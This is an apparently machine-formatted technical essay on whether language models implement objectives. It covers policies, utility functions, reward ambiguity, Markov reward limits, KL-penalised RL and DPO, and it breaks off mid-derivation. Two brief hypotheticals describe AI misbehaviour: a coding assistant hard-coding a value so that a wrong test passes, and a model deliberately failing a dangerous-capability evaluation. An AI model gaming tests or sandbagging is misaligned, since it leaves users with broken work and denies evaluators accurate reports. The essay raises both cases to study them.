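# What objectives trained language models implement: policies, utility functions and the attribution of goals

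## What does it mean to call a language model a policy?

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability to each token (a small unit of text) that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do software agents that write code, browse the web or send email. A language model is a policy in the sense used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning by trial and error. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token or action in every context.

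People also describe language models in terms of goals, saying that a model "wants" to be helpful or "tries" to pass a test. Decision theory has a precise version of this idea, in which an agent maximises a utility function, and much of the discussion of AI risk has taken that version for granted. Whether it fits trained language models matters in practice, because an evaluator who knew a model's objective would have much stronger grounds for predicting its behaviour in untested situations than one who had only a list of its past behaviours.

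The definition of a policy does not include a goal. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train language models, gives the example of a thermostat with a target of 70°F. One policy it might learn is to turn the heater on if the room is below 70°F and off otherwise. This rule gives the same output whether or not anyone describes the thermostat as wanting a warm room.

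### Tokens and probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. For each token in its vocabulary, it computes a logit, a score that can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary and the opening "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

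A decoding method then uses the probabilities to pick a token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. In the same toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 leaves the four words almost level, between 0.23 and 0.27. These are different policies produced by the same weights. The software also has a slight effect. Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the programs developers use for training and for generating text can yield different token probabilities from the same weights. Strictly speaking, then, a policy belongs to the weights together with the settings they run under.

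Generation repeats this step. Han and Hu write it as a decision process with three parts. The state is the prompt plus all tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends the action to the state. A special end token stops the process. The transition involves no chance, so all the randomness comes from the policy, and the probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* is a product of conditional probabilities:

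π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

We can extend the four-word example to a second word, adding "fish" to the vocabulary as a very unlikely first word. If the model gives "the" a probability of 0.6 after "all", and "fish" a probability of 0.9 after "the", then "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.6 = 0.264 and "the fish" has probability 0.33 × 0.9 = 0.297. Greedy decoding outputs "all the", although "the fish" is more probable. Sampling outputs "all the" about 26% of the time, "the fish" about 30%, and something else the remaining 44%. Neither procedure reliably produces the most probable response, so it is inaccurate to say that language models simply output the likeliest text.

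### Messages, tools and histories

For a model that works as an agent, a single token is usually too small a unit to count as an action. An action is instead a whole message or a tool call (a request to run a program, search the web or edit a file), and the environment returns an observation, such as the program's output. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, contrast these many-step episodes with the older way of training chat models, in which an episode ends after one prompt and one response. An agent's messages leave the outside world unchanged, while its tool calls fetch information or change something. The next state therefore depends on more than the tokens the model appends, because a command may succeed, fail or hang.

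The agent also sees only part of the world's state. A coding assistant knows a project through the files it has opened and the commands it has run. For this reason Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, define the policy on the entire history of observations, actions and rewards:

π(aₜ | hₜ), where hₜ = (o₀, a₀, r₀, …, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, oₜ)

In ordinary use, the history usually contains no rewards, since nobody is grading. If two runs reach the same files by different routes, the policy receives different inputs and may respond differently. An evaluation made up of single prompts therefore tests the policy only on the shortest histories, and its results may not hold at the fortieth step of a long task.

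The two levels describe the same computation, because a tool call is a string of tokens whose probability is given by the product above. The written reasoning that many models produce before they act is also such a string. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) has the model first sample a reasoning trace given the goal and the current observation, then sample an action given all three, so the reasoning is an output of the policy that becomes part of its next input.

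### How training shapes the policy

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network processes a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and at each position gives probabilities for the next token. The loss, which training lowers, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that token is "all" and the model gave it a probability of 0.44, the loss is 0.82; at 0.9, it would be 0.11. Gradient descent, the training algorithm, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the average loss. The resulting model continues text well but answers questions unreliably. Lambert notes that such a model might continue "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy.

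Post-training is everything that developers do to the model afterwards. In instruction tuning, they apply the same next-token loss to examples of requests with good responses. In preference tuning, they collect comparisons between pairs of responses and raise the probability of the kind that people, or other models, preferred. They also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. One openly documented recipe, Tülu 3, used about a million instruction examples, a million preference pairs and ten thousand prompts with checkable answers. In some recent recipes, developers train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into one model. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten such specialists. A deployed model's weights therefore result from several losses and rewards applied in succession, so it is a simplification to speak of a single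 "training objective".

Reinforcement learning works on responses that the model generates. A grader gives each response a number, the reward, and the update raises the probability of responses that scored well compared with the others. In Han and Hu's notation, this procedure maximises the expected value of R(x, y) over prompts x and responses y; at the token level, the reward is zero at every step except the last. If a model solves a problem every time, or never, all its answers score the same and the update can't favour any of them. According to Lambert, many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. When the task is to please people, the grader is usually another neural network, a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Because a policy can drift into odd text that such a grader scores highly, developers commonly subtract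 a penalty for distance from the starting model, though many long runs on checkable tasks leave it out.

The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when the distributions P and Q are identical and grows as P puts more probability on outcomes to which Q gives little.

### Utility, reward and four meanings of "objective"

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its utility. If a working software update has utility 1, a broken one −5, and a delay 0, then releasing an update with an 80% chance of working has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2, so an agent with this utility function waits.

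A reward function assigns numbers to states, actions or whole responses. People use it to train or describe a policy, but the policy need not contain it. In Lambert's thermostat example, the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat learns to turn the heater on below 70°F, a rule that includes neither the reward nor the two-degree margin. If an engineer disconnected the reward signal after training, the heater would keep switching as before.

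For a language model, "the model's objective" can mean at least four things. A developer might train a coding assistant by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if all of a project's tests pass and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues list passing tests as an example of a reward. A user might then ask the assistant to make three failing tests pass in a billing program.

| Meaning | Where one would look for it | In the example |
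|---|---|---|
| Training objective: the loss or reward that drove the updates to the weights | The training code | The share of training tasks in which all tests passed |
| As-if objective: a function whose maximisation would reproduce the observed behaviour | Records of behaviour | Perhaps "passing tests, with as few edited lines as possible" |
| Represented objective: a quantity inside the model that ranks options and causally affects which one it chooses | The network's internal activity, and experiments that alter it | Perhaps an internal estimate of whether the tests will pass; perhaps nothing of the kind |
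| Instructed goal: a goal in the prompt or context | The conversation | "Make the three failing tests pass" |

Suppose one of the tests wrongly expects an invoice total of 120 where the specification gives 119. The assistant could write code that returns 120 for that one input. This would have earned the full reward in training, and it satisfies the letter of the request, but it leaves the user with a faulty billing program. If the assistant does this, "maximises the number of passing tests", "follows instructions literally" and "finishes with the least work" all describe what happened.

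Now the user adds a sentence asking the assistant not to write code for special cases and to say if a test is wrong. This changes the instructed goal but not the training objective or the weights, since a prompt alters only the context and the activity inside the network, as Jurafsky and Martin note. If the assistant now reports the bad test and leaves it failing, "maximises passing tests" does not describe its behaviour across both requests, though it still describes how the developer trained it. If the assistant still returns 120, that is some evidence for the description, and it suggests that instructions may not be enough to control this behaviour.

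None of this shows whether the model represents an objective internally. To test this, a researcher would have to find an internal quantity that tracks, say, the chance of passing, artificially raise it for one option, and see whether the assistant switches to that option.

*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* separates the goal from the reward in its notation. The policy receives the goal as an input, in plain language, while a separate function gives the reward at the end of the episode. Training connects the two only to the extent that the reward function checks whether the goal was met. As-if objectives are easier to find. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, start from the result that every language model defines an implicit reward through its token probabilities. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in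 *Beyond Imitation*, interpret even training on demonstrations as learning such a reward.

### The training loss and the frozen weights

A thread on the forum LessWrong, *Does a LLM have a utility function?*, shows how easily people confuse these meanings. One participant answered yes, saying that the model wants the best next token, meaning the most likely one, and that its utility function is "a line of code necessary for training". This participant argued that GPT is a hill-climbing algorithm, which needs a built-in way to assess whether a step goes up. Another replied, "That's the training signal, not the utility function." A third explained that the training code uses an objective function to compute gradients and update the weights, but the weights stay fixed after deployment, so the model's score on that function can no longer affect what it does.

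The reply is right about the training loss. Gradient descent does the optimizing, and the model is the result. Computing the pretraining loss also requires the true next token, which doesn't exist in a new conversation. The description "picks the most likely token" is also wrong for a model that gives its most likely token, "all", a probability of 0.44 and then samples, because it will pick another token more often than not.

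The argument from frozen weights shows that a deployed model does not respond to its training objective, but it leaves open whether the model represents an objective. A chess program's code does not change during a game, yet many such programs use an evaluation function to rank moves. Training could have left a similar procedure in a language model's weights, where it would run at deployment with no further updates. The argument also depends on current practice, as the third participant acknowledged. If developers let a model keep updating its weights while in use, its score would affect its behaviour again.

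Another commenter in the thread took the view that goals belong to the characters a model writes and not to the model itself. A different commenter proposed asking whether a utility function is a useful abstraction, meaning that it compresses the description of how a system makes decisions. Someone objected that nobody can make an AI safe by changing its utility function unless the function is a distinct component of the system. That objection holds for anyone who hopes to edit the objective directly, but compression is the better test for prediction. It is a demanding test because a function that merely lists what the model did in each context compresses nothing.

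## Can any behaviour be described as maximising something?

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, as long as the function can depend on everything that happens. To prove this, let π be a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same context, and let a history be the full sequence of observations and actions in a run.

1. Set u(h) = 1 if every action in the history h is the one π takes at that point, and u(h) = 0 otherwise. Following π earns 1 for certain and no policy can earn more, so π is optimal.
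2. Set u(h) = 0 for every history. All policies earn 0, so all of them are optimal.

Any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function, even that of a program that prints "fish" for ever or a coding assistant that deletes every file it opens. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, by the research group AI Impacts, explains that whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates exactly that history above all others. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this fact in an argument that *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates: any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed.

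A language model that samples its tokens is slightly harder to describe as maximising a utility function. The toy model in the previous section chose "all" with probability 0.44. A policy that mixes two tokens can be optimal only if both lead to equally good results, but then always picking "all" is optimal too, so the utility function can't explain the 44%. One solution is to treat the random number that the software draws as part of the context, which makes the policy deterministic. Another is to add a bonus for randomness to the quantity being maximised, as some training methods do.

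These descriptions predict nothing new. To compute the first function for an untried prompt, an evaluator would already have to know what π does there, which is what they wanted to find out. The function also does not compress the policy. The zero function rules out no behaviour, because every policy maximises it.

### Three objectives, one record of choices

More natural objectives have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a travel assistant has booked three trains for users who asked only for "a train". The last three columns of the table show the best option under each of three objectives.

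| Journey | Options, in the order listed | Booked | Lowest price | Shortest journey | First in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris to Lyon | A: €40, 2 h; B: €60, 3 h | A | A | A | A |
| Lyon to Turin | A: €35, 4 h; B: €50, 5 h | A | A | A | A |
| Turin to Milan | A: €15, 1 h; B: €25, 2 h | A | A | A | A |
| Milan to Rome (new) | A: €60, 4 h; B: €30, 5 h; C: €90, 2 h | ? | B | C | A |

All three objectives fit the existing bookings, and a hundred more of the same kind would not distinguish between them, but the journey to Rome alone does.

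If the assistant books B, its choice is consistent with "lowest price", but also with many compromises between price and time. Suppose the assistant minimises the price plus *w* euros for each hour of travel. Option B then costs 30 + 5*w*, against 60 + 4*w* for A and 90 + 2*w* for C, so B is the best choice whenever *w* is below 20. We can infer from the booking that the assistant acts as if an hour were worth less than €20, and a well-chosen fifth journey could narrow the range further. An evaluator learns most from situations in which the plausible objectives favour different choices. If two objectives favour the same choices in every test and differ only in deployment, the test results can't show which of them better predicts what the assistant will do there.

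### What a policy leaves undetermined

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from behaviour, given a description of the environment. Many reward functions fit the same policy, so the method needs a rule for choosing among them. Ng and Russell's early algorithms, published in 2000, looked for the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, according to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017).

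Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying a reward by a positive number, for example, changes nothing about which behaviour is best. A less obvious case is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

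Here s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. The discount rate γ shrinks later rewards, and the potential Φ is any function of the state that equals zero once the task is over. Over a whole run, the extra terms sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, because the next step's −Φ(s′), discounted by the same γ, cancels each γΦ(s′). Every policy that starts from s₀ gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

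Suppose a coding agent receives an undiscounted reward of 1 for finishing with all tests passing. We can add a potential of 0.5 for the state "has read the specification", so that the agent receives 0.5 when it reads the specification and −0.5 when it leaves that state to finish. If it finishes with all tests passing, its total reward is still 1 whether or not it read the specification. The same policies are optimal with or without the extra term, although someone who looked only at the shaped reward might think the agent values reading specifications.

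A different ambiguity matters more for prediction, because two reward functions can fit the same behaviour in testing but predict different behaviour in deployment. Suppose an agent can install an update or wait, and waiting earns 0. In the test environment, half of all installations succeed. One reward function gives 1 for installing, whether or not it succeeds. Another gives 10 for a success and −8 for a failure. Installing has an expected reward of 1 under both, so both fit an agent that installs. If only 30% of installations succeed in deployment, the first function still favours installing, but under the second the expected reward falls to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−8) = −2.6, which favours waiting.

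Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal policy determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal. A policy whose probabilities also show how much better one action is than another narrows this down, but still leaves open shaping and the shifting of reward between possible results of an action. They also show that wherever a new environment responds to actions differently from the old one, a reward that fits all the old behaviour can take any expected value. This result assumes that rewards may depend on the state an action leads to, as in the update example. Data from several environments reduces the ambiguity, as the fourth journey did for the travel assistant.

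### Trying and failing, or failing on purpose

All of this assumes that the agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They split a policy π into a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the agent's skill, bias and error. For each planner they define an opposite, −p, which treats every reward as if its sign were reversed, so (−p)(R) = p(−R) and therefore (−p)(−R) = p(R). This means an agent that maximises R and one that minimises −R behave identically in every environment, so we can't tell them apart by observing them further.

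Preferring the simpler explanation does not settle the choice between the two. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Reversing two signs adds very little to a program, so the two explanations are about equally simple. Some of the simplest explanations are also empty, such as a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π, combined with a reward of zero. A sensible account of a person would be much longer, they argue, because it would have to specify each bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They prove the claim about sign reversal for any programming language in which such operations are short, but the claim that sensible accounts are longer is a conjecture, which they support with qualitative reasons.

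The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that the result matters in practice. He said it would be ridiculous to suppose that the chess champion Garry Kasparov was trying to lose, and failed, when he won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong replied in a later post, *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*, that he had played chess against his young daughter, tried to lose, and failed. We interpret the two games differently because of background beliefs about prize money and how parents treat their children. Armstrong calls such beliefs normative assumptions, and suggests that language models have learned many of them from human text. When he gave GPT-3 a description of the same weak queen move in both settings, GPT-3's output was that Kasparov definitely wanted to win against the computer, but that against his daughter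 he probably cared more about encouraging her than about winning.

Evaluators of language models face the same choice. A model that fails a test of a dangerous skill may lack the skill or be failing on purpose, and its answers could be identical in both cases. Evaluators could check whether the score rises when the test gives the model a reason to do well, but this still relies on an assumption about the planner, namely that a model with the skill would use it when given a reason.

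### Restrictions that restore content

A utility function becomes informative when we limit what it may depend on. The function in the two-line proof rewards actions directly. If utility may depend only on results, such as which files exist at the end and how much money is left, it can no longer fit every behaviour. For example, an agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a cherry and the cherry for an apple ends up with the same fruit and less money. This is not optimal under any utility function over fruit and money that rises with money. The restriction is harder to apply to a chatbot, because its response is both its action and the most obvious result. We have to specify a later result, such as whether the user's program then runs.

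Allowing only a small family of simple functions also helps. Twenty choices between two trains can form 2²⁰ patterns, or about a million. The rule "minimise price plus *w* euros per hour" can produce at most 21 of them, leaving ties aside, because each choice flips at no more than one value of *w*. If the assistant's bookings match one of those 21 patterns, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Simplicity helps here only because we also fixed the planner, by assuming that the assistant minimises the cost rather than maximises it.

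The remaining safeguard is to fit the function on some situations and test it on others, ideally in a different environment. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea, scoring a utility function by how much better than chance it predicts an agent's decisions. However, the score is as high for an agent that minimises the function as for one that maximises it.

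These restrictions also matter for the coherence theorems, which show that agents meeting certain consistency conditions act as if they maximised expected utility. Critics call the theorems empty, because the agent that trades fruit in a circle might simply enjoy trading. Defenders reply that the theorems assume outcomes that can be described without the path that led to them, and resources such as money that the agent would rather not waste, so they were never about utility functions over whole histories. Under those assumptions, the circular trader is inconsistent. I think this reply answers the charge of emptiness, but anyone who applies a coherence theorem to a language model still has to show, with evidence from outside the theorem, that the model has preferences over outcomes of that kind.

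### Goals that no Markov reward captures

If we restrict which reward functions are allowed, some goals cannot be expressed by any of them. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies Markov rewards, which depend on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on how the agent got there. In one example, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, so four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward makes exactly these four policies the best.

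A case with two states and two actions shows why. Suppose the agent visits both states, and the task is to take a different action in each. If taking action 1 in the left state and action 2 in the right is optimal, then action 1 must be a best action on the left and action 2 on the right. If the reverse policy is also optimal, then action 2 must also be a best action on the left and action 1 on the right. Both actions are then best in both states, so taking the same action in both is optimal too, even though the task forbids it.

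Spelling is a similar case for language models. An editor may accept British or American spelling as long as the writer keeps to one of them. A reward that scores each word separately can't express this preference, because if it accepts "colour" and "color" equally, it also accepts a text that uses both. This limit depends on how the state is described. At the token level, the state includes all the text so far, so a reward on states can check earlier words. The problem returns when the objective is defined more coarsely, such as by a score for each sentence on its own.

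Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward for a task or establishes that none exists. They ran it on batches of 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This counts against assuming that behaviour which looks sensible in every environment must be explained by one fixed reward.

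In reinforcement learning, the opposite view goes by the name of the reward hypothesis. Its author, Richard Sutton, holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when this is true. They take a goal to be a ranking of probability distributions over histories and start from four standard axioms:

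- Completeness: the ranking compares any two options, or counts them as equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, never reverses their order.
- Continuity: for any good, middling and bad option, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as good as the middling one.

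A ranking satisfies all four if and only if some utility function u reproduces it through expected values. This already yields a reward of sorts, since one can pay the agent the change in u at every step, but computing that payment may require a memory of the entire history. To obtain a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on t. The five axioms hold if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ with

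u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t·h is the history h with the step t put in front. The spelling example breaks the fifth axiom. Starting with "colour" makes a British continuation better than an American one, and starting with "color" reverses the order, which no factor between 0 and 1 can do.

A limit on expected spending can lead an agent to violate the axiom of independence. Suppose an agent should finish as many tasks as possible while keeping its expected spending at or below €10. Plan A finishes one task for €10. Plan B finishes three for €11, which is over budget, so A is better. If each plan is mixed at even odds with plan C, which finishes nothing and spends €9, the mixture with A finishes 0.5 tasks on average for €9.50, and the mixture with B finishes 1.5 for €10. Both mixtures are within budget, so the one with B is better and the order has reversed. No utility function over outcomes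 has expected values that give this ranking.

It is partly a matter of taste whether such cases count against the goal or against the reward hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that anyone who accepts the hypothesis must reject goals that can't be compared or can't be measured on a common scale. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve an attitude to risk, and tasks that depend on what the agent could have done. All these results concern rankings, and a policy reveals much less than a ranking. For example, we can't tell how a budget-keeping agent would rank the mixtures from seeing it follow plan A.

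### What a competent policy does reveal

A policy can nevertheless give away a good deal about the world it operates in. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal as an input, such as "reach this state, then that one". The number of steps in such a sequence is its depth, n. They assume that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. They then prove that one can compute from the policy alone an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with

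|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to give the agent a choice between two mutually exclusive goals and observe which one it pursues. For example, one goal might be for a command to work at most 60 times in 100, and the other for it to work more than 60 times. A competent agent pursues the likelier goal, so its choices as the threshold of 60 is varied show how reliable the command is. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error in this estimate is at most about 0.105 at a depth of 51 and about 0.011 at a depth of 5,001.

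Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. But an agent that pursues only immediate results may reveal nothing about these probabilities, even if it is optimal, and competent agents can be badly wrong about rare events. The proof covers only environments that the agent observes fully, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to the conditions in its title and to less general agents.

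This result is nontrivial because it assumes success in the actual environment, which most policies do not achieve. By contrast, as Richens and colleagues point out, Leonard Savage's theorem may let one assign beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that acts at random. But the result is only about what the agent knows. It does not establish that the agent uses its world model to plan, and the agent's goals are given from outside, as when a user instructs a language model. A model that does whatever its prompt asks and a model that follows instructions to further its own goal could both pass every test of competence. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs tasks in which the instructions leave the choice open, as "a train" did for the travel assistant.

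## What objective do the equations of training assign to a model?

A model's behaviour alone does not determine its objective, but developers also know how they trained the model. For each common training method, one can derive the optimal policy. One can also work backwards from a policy to a reward that it maximises.

### Next-token prediction

For a given context, let *p* be the distribution of next tokens in the training data and *q* the model's probabilities. The average loss is

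−Σ p(a) ln q(a) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

where the entropy H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) measures how unpredictable the data are, and D is the KL divergence. Training can't change H(p), so the loss is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Suppose that "So long and thanks for" continues with "all" 80% of the time and with "the" 20% of the time. A model with exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.50. A model that gives "all" 0.99 and "the" 0.01 has a loss of 0.93. The ideal model therefore reproduces the mixture in the data, including the mistakes that people make in writing.

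This match is a property of the weights, not a result the policy acts to bring about when it runs. A deployed model that aimed at a low prediction loss could do very well by writing predictable text, such as "fish" repeated endlessly. Pretraining never rewards this, because the next context comes from the dataset whatever the model predicted. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, similarly contrast likelihood training, which fits each token to the data separately, with reinforcement learning, which takes account of a token's effect on later ones. Under likelihood training, errors can therefore build up when a model generates text, because its own earlier mistakes become part of the context and the training data may contain few contexts like it.

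### The best policy under a reward and a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, developers often maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for distance from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before this stage. For one prompt x, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y) − β D(π‖π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

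where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. If we write out the KL divergence and collect terms, the objective becomes J(π) = β ln Z − β D(π‖π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*.

Suppose a model can give three replies to a prompt, and β = 1.

| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
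|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.47 |

The products add up to Z = 3.14, and dividing by Z gives the last column. Reply C has the highest reward, but the optimal policy gives A almost as often because the reference model gave A more often than C. A policy that always gave C would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of ln(1/0.2) = 1.61, for a net score of 0.39. The unchanged reference model scores 0.90 and the optimal policy 1.14. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives C 99.99% of the time.

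Someone who knew only the reward would predict C every time and would be wrong more than half the time at β = 1. The as-if objective also depends on the reference model's probabilities. *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows this by rewriting the objective as the expected value of R + β ln π_ref, plus β times the policy's entropy. This objective increases with the reward, the text's probability under the reference model, and the variety of the policy's outputs.

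### From the policy back to a reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

R(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. In the example it is −0.14 for A, −1.14 for B and 0.86 for C. Each is the true reward minus ln Z, which is 1.14 here, so the differences are correct. A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and C's is 1 higher than A's. Because ln Z can be different for every prompt, we can't use implicit rewards to tell whether a good reply to one prompt earned more than a good reply to another.

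The calculation also requires the right reference model. The next table varies the reference while keeping the trained policy at 0.43, 0.10 and 0.47. It shifts the implicit rewards so that B's is 0, which makes the rows easy to compare.

| Reference probabilities of A, B, C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (the true reference) | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| One third each | 1.51 | 0 | 1.59 |
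| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 1.51 | 0 | 0.50 |

With the last reference, the trained model gives A a much higher probability than C. An evaluator who has only the finished model therefore can't recover even the order of the rewards. The evaluator can't recover their scale either, because a strong reward under a strong penalty can produce the same policy as a weak reward under a weak one. Rewards of 2, 0 and 4 with a penalty strength of 2, for example, would leave every ratio R/β unchanged, and therefore the policy too.

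A developer who has both sets of weights can use the log ratio to measure which replies a stage of training made more likely, and by how much. The ratio describes the difference between the two models, whether or not either of them represents a reward.

### Reward as evidence

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as the prior, exp(R/β) as the evidence and the optimal policy as the posterior. In the example, the evidence multiplies the odds of C against A by *e*, about 2.72, which changes them from 0.2:0.5 to 0.47:0.43.

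The clearest case is an absolute rule, such as never to swear. Replies with swear words drop to probability zero, and all other replies keep their relative probabilities. A developer could get the same distribution without training by sampling from the original model and discarding every reply that contains a swear word. The retrained model and the filtered original are the same policy and maximise the same objective, although the filtered model's weights have not changed. So the fact that a policy is optimal under a reward is no evidence that the model's weights represent that reward.

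Under the Bayesian reading, if two replies earn the same reward, training should not change the ratio of their probabilities. An evaluator could check this prediction.

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring replies, and researchers who maximised reward alone in translation, dialogue and code generation got less fluent and more repetitive text. Some methods that fit a model to a target distribution without reinforcement learning worked about as well as reinforcement learning with the penalty. Korbak and colleagues therefore infer that fine-tuning succeeds because it fits the target distribution, not because it maximises reward. The argument was stronger in 2022 than it is now, because developers have since trained models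 successfully on mathematics and code with no KL penalty. Losing variety matters less in these tasks, where one correct answer is often enough.

### Direct preference optimisation

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues turned the implicit reward into a training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses human comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which a person prefers reply y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the replies' rewards and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Value Optimization*, give a version of the derivation that goes token by token. When we put implicit rewards in place of r₁ and r₂, the unknown constant cancels, because both replies answer the same prompt. The loss for a pair in which a person preferred y⁺ to y⁻ is then

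−ln σ( β ln(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β ln(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)) )

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so all implicit rewards are zero and the predicted chance of either choice is 50%. The optimal policy in the three-reply example predicts that people prefer C to A with probability σ(1), or 73%. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so training can succeed while both replies become less likely, as long as the rejected reply's probability falls by a larger factor.

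These log ratios contain usable information about quality. In *TreeBoN*, Qiu and colleagues used a DPO-trained model to score unfinished replies, which ordinary reward models score inaccurately because they are trained on complete ones. Their method generates several openings, drops those with low scores and continues the rest in several ways. With equal computation, it won about 60% to 65% of comparisons against the usual method, which generates N full replies and keeps the best. With 6.3% of the computation, it still won 55%.

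### Logits as a Q-function

Another derivation needs no reference model and applies to plain next-token prediction. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function Q(s, a) gives the total future reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The "soft" version adds a bonus for entropy, so that the optimal policy keeps some randomness. If the bonus has a weight of 1, the value of a state and the optimal policy are

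V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over all actions a

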